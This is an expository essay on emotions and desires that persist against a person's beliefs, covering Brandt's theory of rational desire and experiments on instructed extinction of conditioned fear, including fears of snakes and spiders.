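# Desires and emotions that persist against known facts, and what they suggest about goals learned from reward

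## What counts as a desire or emotion that resists known facts

A recalcitrant emotion is one that persists despite conflicting with the person's beliefs. The usual example is a woman who fears the dog next door although she judges it harmless. Telling her that the dog is harmless doesn't help, because she already thinks so. Philosophers first took an interest in such cases as an objection to the theory that an emotion is a kind of judgement. The cases also bear on whether fears and desires learned from reward and punishment will fade as the learner comes to know more.

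Philosophers usually cite the definition in D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)*, where an emotion is recalcitrant when it persists "despite the agent's making a judgement that is in tension with it". Benbaji (2013), *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, gives the example of Jane, who was bitten by a dog as a child and cannot stop fearing dogs, even a puppy she knows is harmless. The bite explains why Jane came to fear dogs, but it is harder to explain why her later knowledge has not removed the fear. Philosophers have offered several theories, some of which liken emotions to perceptions, since a stick in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight.

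Not every conflict between feeling and judgement qualifies. In *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, Grzankowski describes someone who turns a corner, sees a large, brightly coloured snake and is frightened, then recognises the pattern of a harmless species that mimics venomous ones. Her fear conflicts with this judgement for a moment, then fades. In *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, Majeed distinguishes emotions that conflict with a judgement from emotions that occur without one. A hiker may flinch at a shape in the grass before forming any opinion about it, and this fear contradicts none of the hiker's beliefs.

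Desires can be recalcitrant too, although the conflict is harder to pin down. It arises when someone wants a thing but judges that there is nothing good in it. Grzankowski's example, in *A Puzzle for Evaluation Theories of Desire*, is a person waiting by the phone for a message from a new love interest whom they judge to be manipulative and not worth seeing in any respect. If they saw some good in the meeting, the desire would be consistent with their judgement, even if they thought the meeting was a bad idea overall. Grzankowski also points out that someone can want it not to be Monday while believing that it is Monday, without any inconsistency. The requirement that the person see nothing good in what they want matters for much of the evidence on harmful habits. A smoker who knows that cigarettes may kill her but enjoys them sees something good in smoking, so her wish to smoke does not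 conflict with what she knows, even if the harm outweighs the enjoyment.

A desire that no known fact contradicts may last for decades, but its persistence alone does not show whether it would withstand contrary information. One example is the "willing addict", a figure from the philosophy of free will who wants his drug and is glad to want it. Burdman (2024), in *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction*, observes that nothing has tested this man's desire, and that one would have to ask what would happen to it if he changed his mind about the drug. Burdman treats recalcitrance as a matter of degree and applies the term mainly to the lasting disposition to want something, whereas D'Arms and Jacobson apply it to a single episode of emotion.

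He also describes two ways desires ordinarily weaken. Emilio loved hunting with his father as a boy, came to find hunting for sport objectionable, and eventually stopped wanting to hunt. Ann longed to go to a heavy metal concert, went to several, and had a bad time at each. We would find it odd if she still wanted to go. Both people are invented, and Burdman uses them to illustrate what we normally expect. Research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel at holding attitudes that clash, gives some support to Emilio's case. Experiments are needed to establish how reliably real desires behave like Emilio's and Ann's.

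Interpreting any such experiment also requires distinguishing final desires from instrumental ones. A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is a desire for something because one believes it leads to something else. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, contrasts wanting a drink of water with wanting to turn on the tap. He adds that the distinction does not depend on how the desire arose. Someone might associate turning taps with the pleasure of a cool drink for so long that she came to want to turn taps for its own sake. Her desire would then be final, although it began as instrumental. Information easily removes instrumental desires. An investor who wants shares in a company only to make money will stop wanting them when she learns that the price is about to crash. The open question is whether information also removes final desires, particularly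 those produced by training, like the wish to turn taps.

### Brandt's prediction

The moral philosopher Richard Brandt gave the most developed argument that facts can weaken final desires as well, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Brandt hoped to replace talk of what is good with talk of what it is rational to desire, so he needed a test of rational desire that assumed no values. In his test, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, calls the name unfortunate because the process is not a clinical treatment. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person may draw on the accepted science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Brandt excluded the influence of an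 adviser's prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. On his account, a desire is rational if and only if it would survive this process.

Brandt drew his reasons for expecting desires to change in this way from the psychology of conditioning. Piper sets out his account in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*. A few things please or displease us innately. When something neutral regularly accompanies one of them, we come to like or dislike the neutral thing too, and the response spreads to whatever resembles it. We can unlearn a liking by encountering the thing together with something unpleasant, or by encountering it repeatedly without the pleasure that used to accompany it. We can also learn to discriminate, by reminding ourselves how the thing in front of us differs from the things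 that produced our response. Brandt's argument relies most on discrimination, because a person can practise it by thinking. Someone who fears all dogs because one dog bit her has generalised from an untypical example, and on Brandt's view her aversion should shrink if she reminds herself of this often and vividly enough.

Piper doubts that it works as well for deep-rooted desires. A man who craves wealth because he grew up poor may find that reflecting on his childhood strengthens the craving, since his early poverty now gives him a reason to congratulate himself.

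Brandt himself worried that the test might classify too many desires as irrational. If a desire is irrational whenever it could conceivably weaken as a person keeps reminding herself that a thing is distinct from the pleasures that once accompanied it, then almost every learned liking is irrational. Piper quotes examples from him, including a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. Someone may like carols because she heard them as a child in a warm house full of presents. If she told herself every day that carols are not presents, she might like them less, but the exercise would not correct any mistake she had made about carols.

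Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the repeated reminders would actually diminish it. Piper objects that "would actually" still describes a hypothetical situation, so Brandt is still talking about what is conceivable. This objection seems too quick, because we can test some claims about hypothetical situations, such as the claim that a lump of sugar would dissolve in water. But Piper is right that a firm line between the conceivable and the actual would require Brandt to wait and see which desires diminish. This is not a drawback for anyone who wants to know how desires behave.

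A more serious difficulty with Brandt's test as it stands is that no result could show that a desire had resisted a fact that counted against it. Brandt accepted that some desires may resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and he classed these as rational. Sennett concludes that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger therefore has a rational desire to eat, and that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and his job has a rational desire to drink. Brandt's definition of relevance creates the same problem, because it counts information as relevant only if it affects the desire. In Piper's example, if what medical journals report about the liver doesn't affect a drinker's thirst, that information is irrelevant by Brandt's definition.

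Once someone specifies in advance which facts bear on a desire, Brandt's claim becomes a testable prediction that mistaken fears and desires, including final ones, will diminish when people repeatedly and vividly confront those facts. Sennett suggests that some desires would weaken under this process, others would arise or grow stronger, and the rest would not respond. Sorting the results this way would show where the prediction fails.

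Even if a desire weakens when someone thinks about the facts, that does not show that the facts refuted it. Hubin imagines wanting tripe for dinner, then losing the appetite after thinking vividly and repeatedly about where tripe comes from. The diner had no false belief about tripe, and the information removed the appetite only by triggering squeamishness.

### What a study has to show

To show that a desire or emotion resists a known fact, a study has to establish that the person believes the fact, that the fact is relevant to the desire or emotion, and that the person still has it.

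Someone who has been told a fact may not believe it. A drinker may have read a pamphlet without being convinced, and people have a motive to disbelieve unwelcome news. Burdman cites a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which heavy coffee drinkers were much more reluctant than others to accept a report that caffeine damages health. Belief may also waver, so that someone thinks a drug dangerous in the doctor's office and harmless an hour later with the drug in hand. In either case, the person does not have the desire and the belief at the same time. Researchers should therefore ask people what they believe, preferably at the moment of the response. Avoidance alone is not enough to establish the belief. D'Arms and Jacobson note that phobic people and ordinary frightened people behave less alike overall than their avoidance suggests.

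Whether a fact bears on a response depends on what the response is about. D'Arms and Jacobson concede that some people who seem to be afraid of flying may really be afraid of having a panic attack on the plane. Crash statistics do not contradict that fear, so it would not be surprising if it persisted despite them. Desires raise a similar problem, as the smoker who enjoys her cigarettes shows. So do likings such as the one for Christmas carols, because it is hard to name any fact that would contradict them.

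A researcher needs to know how much of the response remains and for how long. The fright at the harmless snake was real but brief. Many responses fall by half and stay there, so they are both weakened and recalcitrant. Reports of inner struggle are a poor guide because, as Grzankowski argues, a person can cower at a spider she firmly believes to be harmless without feeling conflicted.

How people encounter the contrary fact also matters. They may be told it, as when an experimenter announces that no more shocks will come. A therapist may argue with them, going through their reasons for expecting disaster. Or they may experience the contrary outcome, as when they stroke a dog and aren't bitten. Some interventions, most clearly drugs, change responses without conveying any information about the thing feared or wanted. *Effects of Approach-Avoidance Training on the Extinction and Return of Fear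 Responses* used a joystick task for this purpose, training movements towards or away from a picture.

Real treatments mix these routes. Sennett points to therapies that combine confrontation with the facts and relaxation or hypnosis, on the theory that a relaxed patient absorbs the facts better. He argues that the improvement then can't be credited to the facts alone. He makes the same complaint about Brandt's procedure. Repetition, vividness and good timing add no evidence for a proposition, so if a desire fades only after the hundredth vivid reminder, the cause may be the drill rather than the information. An experimenter's announcement also carries some of the prestige that Brandt wanted to exclude.

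### The basic experiment

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from one design, fear conditioning, in which experimenters create a small new fear and then try to remove it. They repeatedly present a neutral stimulus, the cue (textbooks say "conditioned stimulus"), together with something unpleasant, the outcome ("unconditioned stimulus"), until the cue alone evokes a response. A second neutral stimulus, the control, never precedes the outcome. If people react more to the cue than to the control, they have learned something about the cue and are not merely nervous about wearing electrodes in a laboratory.

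In *Increased perceived self-efficacy facilitates the extinction of fear in healthy participants*, for instance, experimenters showed participants two inkblots, each for eight seconds. They first showed each inkblot three times without a shock. They then showed each one ten times, and on 60 per cent of the showings of one inkblot they gave the participant a mild half-second shock to the lower arm. They gave shocks on only some showings because fear learned this way takes longer to fade, which leaves more to observe. Afterwards they showed each inkblot another ten times with no shocks. This last phase is extinction, the decline of a learned response when the cue keeps appearing without the outcome.

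Many experiments also test for the return of fear, in which an extinguished fear reappears after a delay, a change of place or a new shock. *Fear conditioning depends on the nature of the unconditional stimulus* describes one version, called renewal, in which extinction takes place in a different setting from the original learning. The settings can be quite artificial. In *Attentional Control and Fear Extinction in Subclinical Fear*, participants saw photographs of two rooms, each with a lamp that lit up blue or yellow. The researchers paired one colour with a shock in the first room, carried out extinction in the second, and tested what fear remained the next day. They had adjusted the shock for each person until it was "definitely annoying but not painful", which matters when comparing such fears with Jane's.

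Researchers measure the response in several ways, and which one they choose matters a good deal here.

Expectancy ratings record how strongly a person expects the outcome. In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, participants had five seconds after the cue appeared to move a cursor along a scale from −5 (sure of no shock) to +5 (sure of a shock). Skin conductance measures sweating through electrodes on two fingers. It rises with any kind of arousal, including pleasant surprise. The startle blink is more specific to fear. A sudden loud noise makes anyone blink, and people blink harder when they are afraid. Electrodes near the eye record how strongly the muscle contracts. Liking ratings record how pleasant or unpleasant a person finds the cue itself, again often from −5 to +5. Avoidance is behavior such as keeping away from the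 cue or pressing a button to escape it.

While people are learning the fear, the measures tend to agree. In the first of the two studies in *Facilitating translational science in anxiety disorders by adjusting extinction training*, expectancy, skin conductance and the startle blink all came to differ between the cue and the control. Later, the measures can disagree. *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement* tested whether phasing out the shocks would prevent the return of fear better than stopping them at once. Phasing them out worked better as measured by the startle blink, but not by skin conductance or people's ratings of how the cue and shock went together.

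Such disagreements make it hard to measure fear with a single number, but they are close to being exactly what the study of recalcitrance is about. An expectancy rating is the closest thing in the experiment to a statement of belief. If a person blinks hard and still expects the shock, her fear agrees with her belief, and she may only need better information. But if she still blinks hard after rating a shock as impossible, her fear has persisted even though she no longer believes a shock will come.

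### The learning rule and the return of fear

The best-known account of how such learning proceeds is a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In its simplest form, for a single cue, it reads:

change in V = α(λ − V)

V is the strength of the association between cue and outcome, or, roughly, how much of the outcome the learner expects when the cue appears. λ (lambda) is the highest value of V that the outcome on the present trial can support, which is a fixed positive number when the shock comes and zero when it doesn't. The difference λ − V is the prediction error, the gap between what occurs and what the learner expected. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the fraction of this gap the learner closes on one trial. The full rule has separate rates for the cue and the outcome, and it replaces the V inside the brackets with the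 sum of V for all the cues present.

Under this rule, people learn from surprise. The first shocks are unexpected, so the gap between V and λ is wide and V rises quickly. Once V has nearly reached λ, further shocks barely change it. In extinction, λ is zero, so the quantity in brackets is negative and V falls, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Extinguished fear often returns after some time has passed, when the learner meets the cue in a new place, or after a single shock delivered without the cue. If extinction only lowered V, a long enough extinction would bring V almost to zero, and the learner would have no association left to recover. Most researchers therefore hold that extinction adds a second memory, in which no shock follows the cue, while the first memory survives. The two compete, and the second seems to depend more heavily on the place and time in which the learner acquired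 it, so the first prevails when the surroundings change. This indirect argument establishes that some of the original learning outlasts extinction, but it leaves open whether extinction also weakens that learning to some degree.

This complicates Brandt's prediction, since he took extinction as one of his models for how people unlearn a desire. Repeated reminders may weaken a desire without removing it, so that it can return in another setting, in which case a study that measures it only at the end of the session will overstate the change. The Rescorla-Wagner rule raises a different doubt about the prediction. V changes only on trials, when the cue appears and the outcome either follows or doesn't, and the rule has no term for what the learner has heard or worked out. Taken literally, the rule implies that if the experimenter tells a person that the shocks are over, and she believes it, her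 fear should stay exactly the same.

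## Telling people that the shock will not come

People can learn a fear from words alone. In 1937 the psychologists Cook and Harris told participants that an electric shock would follow a coloured light. They never presented the two together, but the participants still began to sweat when they saw the light. Mertens, Boddez and colleagues trace research on instructed fear to this experiment in *A review on the effects of verbal instructions in human fear conditioning*, and list many later experiments that used other measures. When the cue is present, people who have only heard about a shock have a faster heartbeat and blink harder at a loud noise. Children who heard that an unfamiliar animal had sharp teeth and claws took longer to touch a box that supposedly held it.

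Fear learned from words also behaves much like fear learned from shocks, in that it undergoes extinction and can return afterwards.

According to Mertens and colleagues, Olsson and Phelps (2004) did find one difference. They compared people who had received shocks while seeing a picture of a face, people who had watched a film of someone else receiving the shocks, and people who had only been told that shocks would come. They then showed the faces again, sometimes clearly and sometimes masked, meaning that another image replaced the face before people could consciously see it. Skin conductance rose by a similar amount in all three groups when the faces were clearly visible, but when the faces were masked, it rose only in those who had received or watched the shocks.

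One explanation is that fear learned from words depends on recognising the cue and remembering what was said about it, while shocks also produce a response that needs no recognition. If so, telling people that the shocks are over might remove only the part of their fear that depends on recognition. But Olsson and Phelps did not test whether words could remove either kind of fear, and Mertens and colleagues treat the masking result as initial evidence.

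The result matters because psychologists disagree about how many processes produce learned fear. Dual-process theories hold that much fear learning happens automatically in the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, and that language has little or no influence there. Single-process theories hold that people fear a cue only because they consciously expect something bad to follow it. On this view, anyone who really stops expecting the shock should stop being afraid by every measure, so nobody could have a recalcitrant fear of a shock.

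### Words against a fear learned from shocks

In instructed extinction, experimenters first teach people to fear a cue by pairing it with real shocks, then tell them that no more shocks will come. Mertens and colleagues conclude that in most studies this removes the fear immediately and completely, on all measures. Experimenters have also told people that two cues will swap roles, so that the shock will now follow the cue that used to be safe. Skin conductance responses then reverse, and in an experiment by Mertens and De Houwer the startle blink reversed too.

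People's fears can even follow from conclusions they draw themselves. Lovibond (2003) gave participants shocks after two pairs of cues, A with B and C with D. He then told them that A was safe. They became more afraid of B than of D, although he had said nothing about B. Presumably they worked out that if A had not caused the shock, B must have. Raes and colleagues (2011) extinguished participants' fear of a cue for a loud noise by repeatedly showing the cue in silence, then interrupted the experiment and announced a technical fault. Some participants heard only that the fault had been fixed. Others heard that it had stopped the noises from playing, and their fear of the cue rose sharply. The silent trials had reassured them partly as evidence that the cue was safe, and they lost that evidence once the fault explained the silence.

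These results are hard to explain if fear is closed off from the rest of what a person knows. But they mostly concern expectancy ratings and skin conductance. According to Mertens and colleagues, instructed extinction seems less complete when researchers measure how much people like the cue, when the shock is very intense, and when the cue is a picture of a snake or spider. The usual result therefore applies to fears of neutral cues, such as coloured squares, that people learned from moderate shocks less than an hour earlier.

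Some studies have found that fear persists after people are told the shocks are over. When Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2012) told participants this, they immediately stopped expecting the shock, and their skin conductance no longer distinguished the cue from the control. But they still blinked harder during the cue. This comes close to what would count as recalcitrance.

But Mertens and colleagues cite two studies by Luck and Lipp, along with their own reversal experiment, in which verbal instructions did abolish the difference in startle. They think the evidence as a whole favours the single-process view, mainly because instructed and conditioned fears respond to the same circumstances and because instructions alter conditioned fear so readily. This is a good argument against the claim that language cannot change fears learned from shocks. It works less well against a weaker dual-process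 theory, in which instructions remove most of the fear but leave a small automatic part, and Mertens and colleagues accept that this version fits many of the same results.

They also suggest how a single-process theorist could explain Sevenster's finding. Startle may depend on a quick judgement of how likely the shock is at that moment, while ratings depend on a more considered one. Even if this is right, a person whose quick judgement keeps making her flinch after she has sincerely concluded that no shock is coming still has a fear that conflicts with what she believes.

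### Adding instructions to the learning rule

In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016) added a term for instructions to the Rescorla-Wagner learning rule to find out how what people are told combines with the shocks they receive. Participants saw two images, one of which came with a mild shock about a third of the time. The researchers swapped the images' roles three times during the experiment. They told 30 participants about the arrangement at the start and announced each swap, while another 38 had to learn both from the shocks alone.

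After each announcement, participants saw each image at least twice before the newly dangerous one was followed by a shock. Any change during this interval had to come from the announcement, since no shock had yet confirmed it. Participants already sweated more at the newly dangerous image than at the formerly dangerous one, a reversal of their earlier skin conductance responses.

The new term in the rule, ρ (rho), sets how far an announcement swaps the V values of the two images, where V is how strongly the learner expects the shock. When ρ is 1, the images swap values completely, and when it is 0, the announcement has no effect and V changes only through experience. Atlas and colleagues found that the ρ that best matched people's skin conductance was 0.943 for participants who heard the announcements and, as expected, 0 for those who heard nothing. When the researchers fitted the rule to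 each instructed person separately, the average fell to 0.69 and individuals varied a good deal, so the announcements seem to have worked only partly for some people.

These figures come from the 20 people in each group whose skin conductance differed between the two images before the first exchange. Excluding the others makes sense, because people who hadn't learned the fear couldn't reverse it, but it means the figures describe people who learned readily.

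Atlas and colleagues also scanned participants' brains during the task. They calculated V for each trial in two ways, once swapping the values at each announcement and once letting only shocks change them, and looked for regions where activity rose and fell with either version. The version with the swaps matched activity in parts of the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward and punishment, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. Activity in the amygdala matched the version based on shocks alone, even in people who had heard the announcements. Just after an announcement, the right amygdala still responded more to the image that had stopped being dangerous.

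A dual-process theorist would predict this brain result, but it does not establish that the participants were still afraid. Their skin conductance had reversed while their amygdala response had not, so the amygdala response was not enough to keep them sweating at the old image. Atlas and colleagues found that the people whose skin conductance reversed least had the largest lingering response in the right amygdala, but they describe this analysis as exploratory, and with 20 people it is only weak evidence. Dual-process theorists would in any case expect the effect to be clearer in startle than in skin conductance.

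### An experiment with a second day

In *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020) measured startle and skin conductance, and brought participants back after 24 hours to see whether their fear had returned. They randomly assigned students at the University of Greifswald to three groups, and 40 in each group completed the first day. The students saw photographs of two faces with neutral expressions. They received a shock to the ankle on nine of the twelve showings of one face, at a level each of them had judged "highly unpleasant, but not painful". The other face never came with a shock.

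An experimenter then told the uninstructed group only that the experiment would continue after a short break. She told the instructed group that there would be no more shocks. She told the electrode-removal group the same thing, took the electrode off their ankles, and pointed out that she had done so. All the students then saw each face twelve more times without shocks.

From the first face onwards, skin conductance was lower in both groups that had been told the shocks were over than in the uninstructed group. Removing the electrode made no further difference. However, the uninstructed students reacted strongly to both faces after the break, perhaps because they wondered whether the faces had changed roles. So although the instructions certainly kept people calmer, this part of the experiment cannot establish that they removed a fear of one particular face.

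Startle took longer to decline. Wendt and colleagues scored each blink on a scale where ten points equal one standard deviation of that person's blinks. When the face that had come with shocks was first shown, the uninstructed students blinked about 7.8 points harder than between faces, and the instructed students about 4.6 points harder. The instructed students also blinked 3.9 points harder at the safe face, so much of their remaining startle was probably general unease. Blinks stayed clearly above their final level for five trials in the uninstructed group, three in the instructed group and two in the electrode-removal group. By the end of the day, no group blinked harder at either face than between faces.

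The students rated the face that had come with shocks as less pleasant than the other face, and the instructions had no statistically significant effect on these ratings. A further analysis found strong evidence that the uninstructed group still disliked the face after extinction, but weaker evidence of this in the two groups that had been told the shocks were over. It is therefore unclear whether the instructions reduced the dislike.

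The next day, 112 students completed the second session. Wendt and colleagues first showed them each face four times with no electrode attached. Skin conductance did not differ between the faces, but the students blinked about 1.5 points harder at the one that had come with shocks. The researchers then attached the electrode and told everyone that any of the previous day's stimuli might occur again. Blinks became much stronger overall, and skin conductance again rose more for the face that had come with shocks. Hearing on the first day that the shocks were over had not detectably protected the students. If anything, the group that had heard this and kept the electrode on had the largest overall rise in skin conductance. A single unannounced shock later in the session also produced no difference between the groups, but this test was less sensitive because the students' fear had not fully subsided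 by then.

Wendt and colleagues conclude that instructions speed up extinction but hardly affect the return of fear. When the electrode was put back on their ankles, the students had good reason to expect shocks, because an experimenter had just told them that shocks were possible. Their fear was consistent with what they had been told, so its return is not evidence that fear resists known facts.

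The test without the electrode is more relevant. The students could easily have worked out that they couldn't be shocked without an electrode. Their skin conductance is consistent with their having realized this, but their startle is not. The effect was small, about 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the researchers did not ask the students what they expected. Wendt and colleagues also point out that they measured skin conductance just after a face appeared and startle several seconds later, close to when the shock used to come. Startle may therefore have differed from skin conductance because danger had once been nearer at that point, rather than because a separate memory system controls it. That would explain the difference between the two measures, but not why people flinched more at a face that could no longer precede a shock.

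### Whether the effect lasts

A few other researchers have tested whether instructions reduce fear on a later day. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 242 studies of spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished fear over time. According to the review, instructions reduced recovery in an experiment by Javanbakht and colleagues, but Wendt and colleagues later failed to replicate the effect.

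The two experiments conflict less than this implies. Javanbakht's team paired coloured lamps with a loud noise, then told participants before extinction that the noise would no longer follow one of the lamps. As Wendt and colleagues describe the results, this information reduced fear the next day only in people who heard it again just before the test. People who had heard it only on the first day feared that lamp as much as another lamp they had been told nothing about. Wendt's students did not hear the reassurance again either, and it made no difference for them. Also, the effect size that Anderson and colleagues quote for Wendt's experiment, an R² of 0.027, is for a difference between the groups in how hard they blinked overall, not in how much they feared the face that had been paired with shocks.

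Scheveneels and colleagues (2019) told some participants before extinction that the outcome was extremely unlikely for the rest of the experiment. When the researchers later tested for a return of fear, these participants expected the outcome less than others did. The statement still applied at the test, so they could rely on it.

One possible reason a statement might have to be repeated is that, under the learning rule, people learn only from surprise. Someone who already believes that no shock will come is not surprised when none does, so she learns little from the trials without shocks and may leave with a weaker extinction memory than someone who had to find out for herself. Wendt and colleagues consider this explanation for why skin conductance rose most in their instructed group, but they note that Scheveneels's result counts against it. They also suggest that the statement might be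 part of the setting in which extinction took place. Without it, the setting on the second day would be slightly different, and people would be less likely to recall what they learned during extinction.

Either way, the information seems to reduce fear mainly while people have it in mind. This fits Brandt's requirement that a person bring the facts to mind at an appropriate time. It gives less support to his expectation that the response will diminish, since people who heard the fact only once were no less afraid a day later. The evidence is thin, however, because Javanbakht's team tested only 40 people and measured only their skin conductance.

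Experiments that ask people to think differently about the cue, rather than telling them that the danger is over, have had mixed results. Anderson and colleagues review one experiment, with 30 participants, in which such reappraisal during extinction reduced fear 30 days later, and another in which it made no difference after a week. They did not combine the studies statistically, because the methods varied too much, and they warn that skin conductance and startle results often conflict.

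### Whether participants believed what they heard

All of this evidence depends on participants believing the experimenter. Wendt and colleagues do not report checking whether their students did. A student who has just received nine shocks and still has the electrode on her ankle might reasonably doubt that the shocks are over. Mertens and colleagues suggest that instructions need to come from a credible experimenter to have strong effects, and participants in psychology experiments have some reason to be suspicious. In the inkblot experiment on perceived self-efficacy, for instance, the experimenters falsely told half the participants that they were in the top one per cent at coping with stress. This made their fear easier to extinguish, and the benefit persisted in a later test even after the experimenters had admitted inventing the feedback.

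Removing the electrode makes the reassurance more believable. If disbelief were the main reason startle outlasted the instructions, removal should have made a large difference. In Wendt's experiment it shortened the decline by about one trial, and in an earlier experiment by Luck and Lipp it made no difference to skin conductance. Doubt may therefore explain some of the remaining startle, but probably not all of it.

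Sevenster's experiment gives better evidence, because the participants rated how much they expected the shock. But the experimenter had just told them that no shocks would come, so they may have given the ratings that seemed to be wanted. Mertens and colleagues address this worry in general, arguing that participants in the more complicated experiments could hardly guess what results the researchers hope for. This is plausible for Lovibond's four cues, but much less so for instructed extinction, where anyone can guess that people are supposed to calm down.

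People can also calm themselves deliberately, without changing their minds about the danger. Hill (1967) told some participants that the intelligent thing to do was not to become conditioned, and they sweated less at the cue than participants who were told the opposite. Lissek and colleagues (2007) offered people 50 dollars for controlling their emotional responses to a threat of shock, and the participants weakened even their startle blinks. Effort may therefore account for some of the drop in fear after people are told that no shock will come. If so, experiments that use such announcements overestimate how much the information itself reduces fear, but they underestimate it if participants doubted the experimenter.

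Both problems are less likely with the announcements in Atlas's experiment. Each announcement was true, and the shocks that followed soon confirmed it, so participants had reason to trust the next one. They also had to become more afraid of an image that had been safe, and trying to stay calm would not explain that.

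## Fears of snakes and spiders, taste aversions and disgust

In the experiments where an announcement removed a learned fear, the cue was usually a coloured shape, a light or a photograph of a neutral face. Psychologists once assumed that people and animals could learn to fear any cue equally well. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* describes two challenges to this assumption: John Garcia and Robert Koelling's work on rats that fell ill after drinking, and Martin Seligman's theory of preparedness.

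Seligman proposed in 1971 that evolution has prepared people to learn certain fears. This would explain why phobias of snakes, which threatened our distant ancestors, are so much more common than phobias of motorcycles. *On the resistance to extinction of fear conditioned to angry faces* (Rowles, Lipp and Mallan, 2012) lists four marks of a prepared fear. People learn it only when the outcome is unpleasant, they can learn it from a single pairing, it is slow to extinguish, and information that the outcome will not occur does not diminish it. If Seligman was right about the last of these, prepared fears by their nature persist even when people know they are safe.

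Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, developed the idea into a theory of the brain. They propose a "fear module", centred on the amygdala, that evolved long before language and is largely encapsulated, meaning cut off from the rest of what a person knows. An animal that fails to react to a real snake may die, while one that reacts to a stick wastes only a little energy, so it is safer to react before analysing the situation fully. They also point out that the diagnostic manual of the time defined phobias partly by the patient's recognition that the fear is excessive.

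The evolutionary argument gives a good reason for fear to start quickly, but less reason for it to continue once the person has had time to think. A fear that stopped as soon as the person saw that the "snake" was a stick would be just as safe. Öhman and Mineka accept that starting and continuing are separate matters, so encapsulation needs its own evidence.

### Snakes, spiders and the end of the shocks

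The best-known evidence comes from Hugdahl and Öhman (1977), in *Effects of instruction on acquisition and extinction of electrodermal responses*. One group saw pictures of a snake and a spider, and another saw a circle and a triangle. In each group, a shock followed one picture ten times and never followed the other. The experimenters then told half the participants that there would be no more shocks and removed the shock electrode. This abolished the learned skin conductance response in people who had seen the shapes but made no difference in people who had seen the animals.

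*Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning* (Luck and Lipp, 2016) describes the results more fully, which makes them harder to interpret. When pictures stay on the screen for several seconds, researchers can divide the skin conductance response into an early part, which mostly reflects attention to the picture, and a later part, which mostly reflects anticipation of the shock. In people who had seen the snake and spider, the early part survived the announcement, but the later part had disappeared whether or not they had heard it. In people who had seen the circles and triangles, the later part persisted even after they were told that the shocks were over, so on this measure the fear that resisted the announcement was fear of the shapes.

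Hugdahl (1978) then tested whether the fear required real shocks. Some participants received shocks, while others were only told that a shock would sometimes follow one of the pictures. The experimenter then told everyone that no shocks would come and removed the electrode. In both groups, people who had seen snakes or spiders still showed a larger early response to the picture that had signalled danger, but people who had seen shapes did not. So a fear of snakes or spiders created by a verbal warning alone could persist after a verbal assurance of safety. But because everyone heard the assurance, we can't tell from this experiment how much it reduced the fear.

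Luck and Lipp describe eight experiments of this kind, and in six of them fear of snakes and spiders survived the announcement. Four of the six came from Öhman and his collaborators and two from Lipp's laboratory, which is some evidence that the result does not depend on one team. In one of the two from Lipp's laboratory, Luck and Lipp showed every participant a snake, a spider, a bird and a fish, to rule out the possibility that people who see only frightening animals are more anxious throughout. The later part of the response survived, but the early part did not. In the other, by Lipp and Edwards, the later part again survived for snakes and spiders but not for flowers and mushrooms, while the announcement's effect on the early part did not clearly differ between the two sets. Some of the response therefore outlasted the announcement in all six experiments, but it was not consistently the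 same part. In one of the six, by Soares and Öhman, the surviving response was also smaller in people who had heard the announcement.

The two exceptions come from Cook, Hodes and Lang (1986). In the one they described in detail, people who heard the announcement stopped responding differently to the two pictures, whichever kind of picture they had seen. The difference lasted only in people who had received shocks with pictures of a snake or spider and had not heard the announcement.

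The experimenters removed the electrode in all eight of these experiments, so disbelief is a less likely explanation than in many experiments with neutral cues. Researchers also usually ask participants afterwards whether they believed the announcement.

It is less clear that the announcement contradicted the fear. Many people are already wary of snakes, and hearing that the shocks have ended gives them no new information about snakes. The control picture partly addresses this, since participants who got shocks with the snake saw the spider without them, and general wariness should affect responses to both. But Lovibond and colleagues (1993) suggested that shocks might bring out an existing wariness of the picture they accompany. Öhman and Mineka reply that this effect wears off too quickly to explain responses that typically last for 10 to 20 showings without shocks. If Lovibond and colleagues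 are even partly right, some of the remaining fear is a fear of snakes that participants were given no reason to drop.

### Instructions that reverse the fear

In other experiments, people's fear of these animals changed when they were told that the danger had moved. In McNally's experiment (1981), which Mertens and colleagues describe, a shock followed a picture of a snake until the experimenter announced that it would now follow only a picture of a spider. Participants' skin conductance responses then reversed. Atlas and Phelps (2018), in *Prepared stimuli enhance aversive learning without weakening the impact of verbal instructions*, found that responses reversed immediately whether or not the pictures showed snakes and spiders. People who saw those animals had a higher learning rate (α in the Rescorla-Wagner rule), so they adjusted faster to the shocks themselves. The faster learning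 fits what Seligman would predict, but the responses did not show the resistance to information that he also predicted.

These results refute the claim that words cannot affect a prepared fear, but they do not rule out that a small part of the fear remains. Suppose the announcement removes four-fifths of a person's fear of the snake and makes her fully afraid of the spider. She will now respond more strongly to the spider than to the snake, although a fifth of her old fear is still there. An announcement that all shocks have ended is a better test for remaining fear, because it gives her no new fear to hide the old one.

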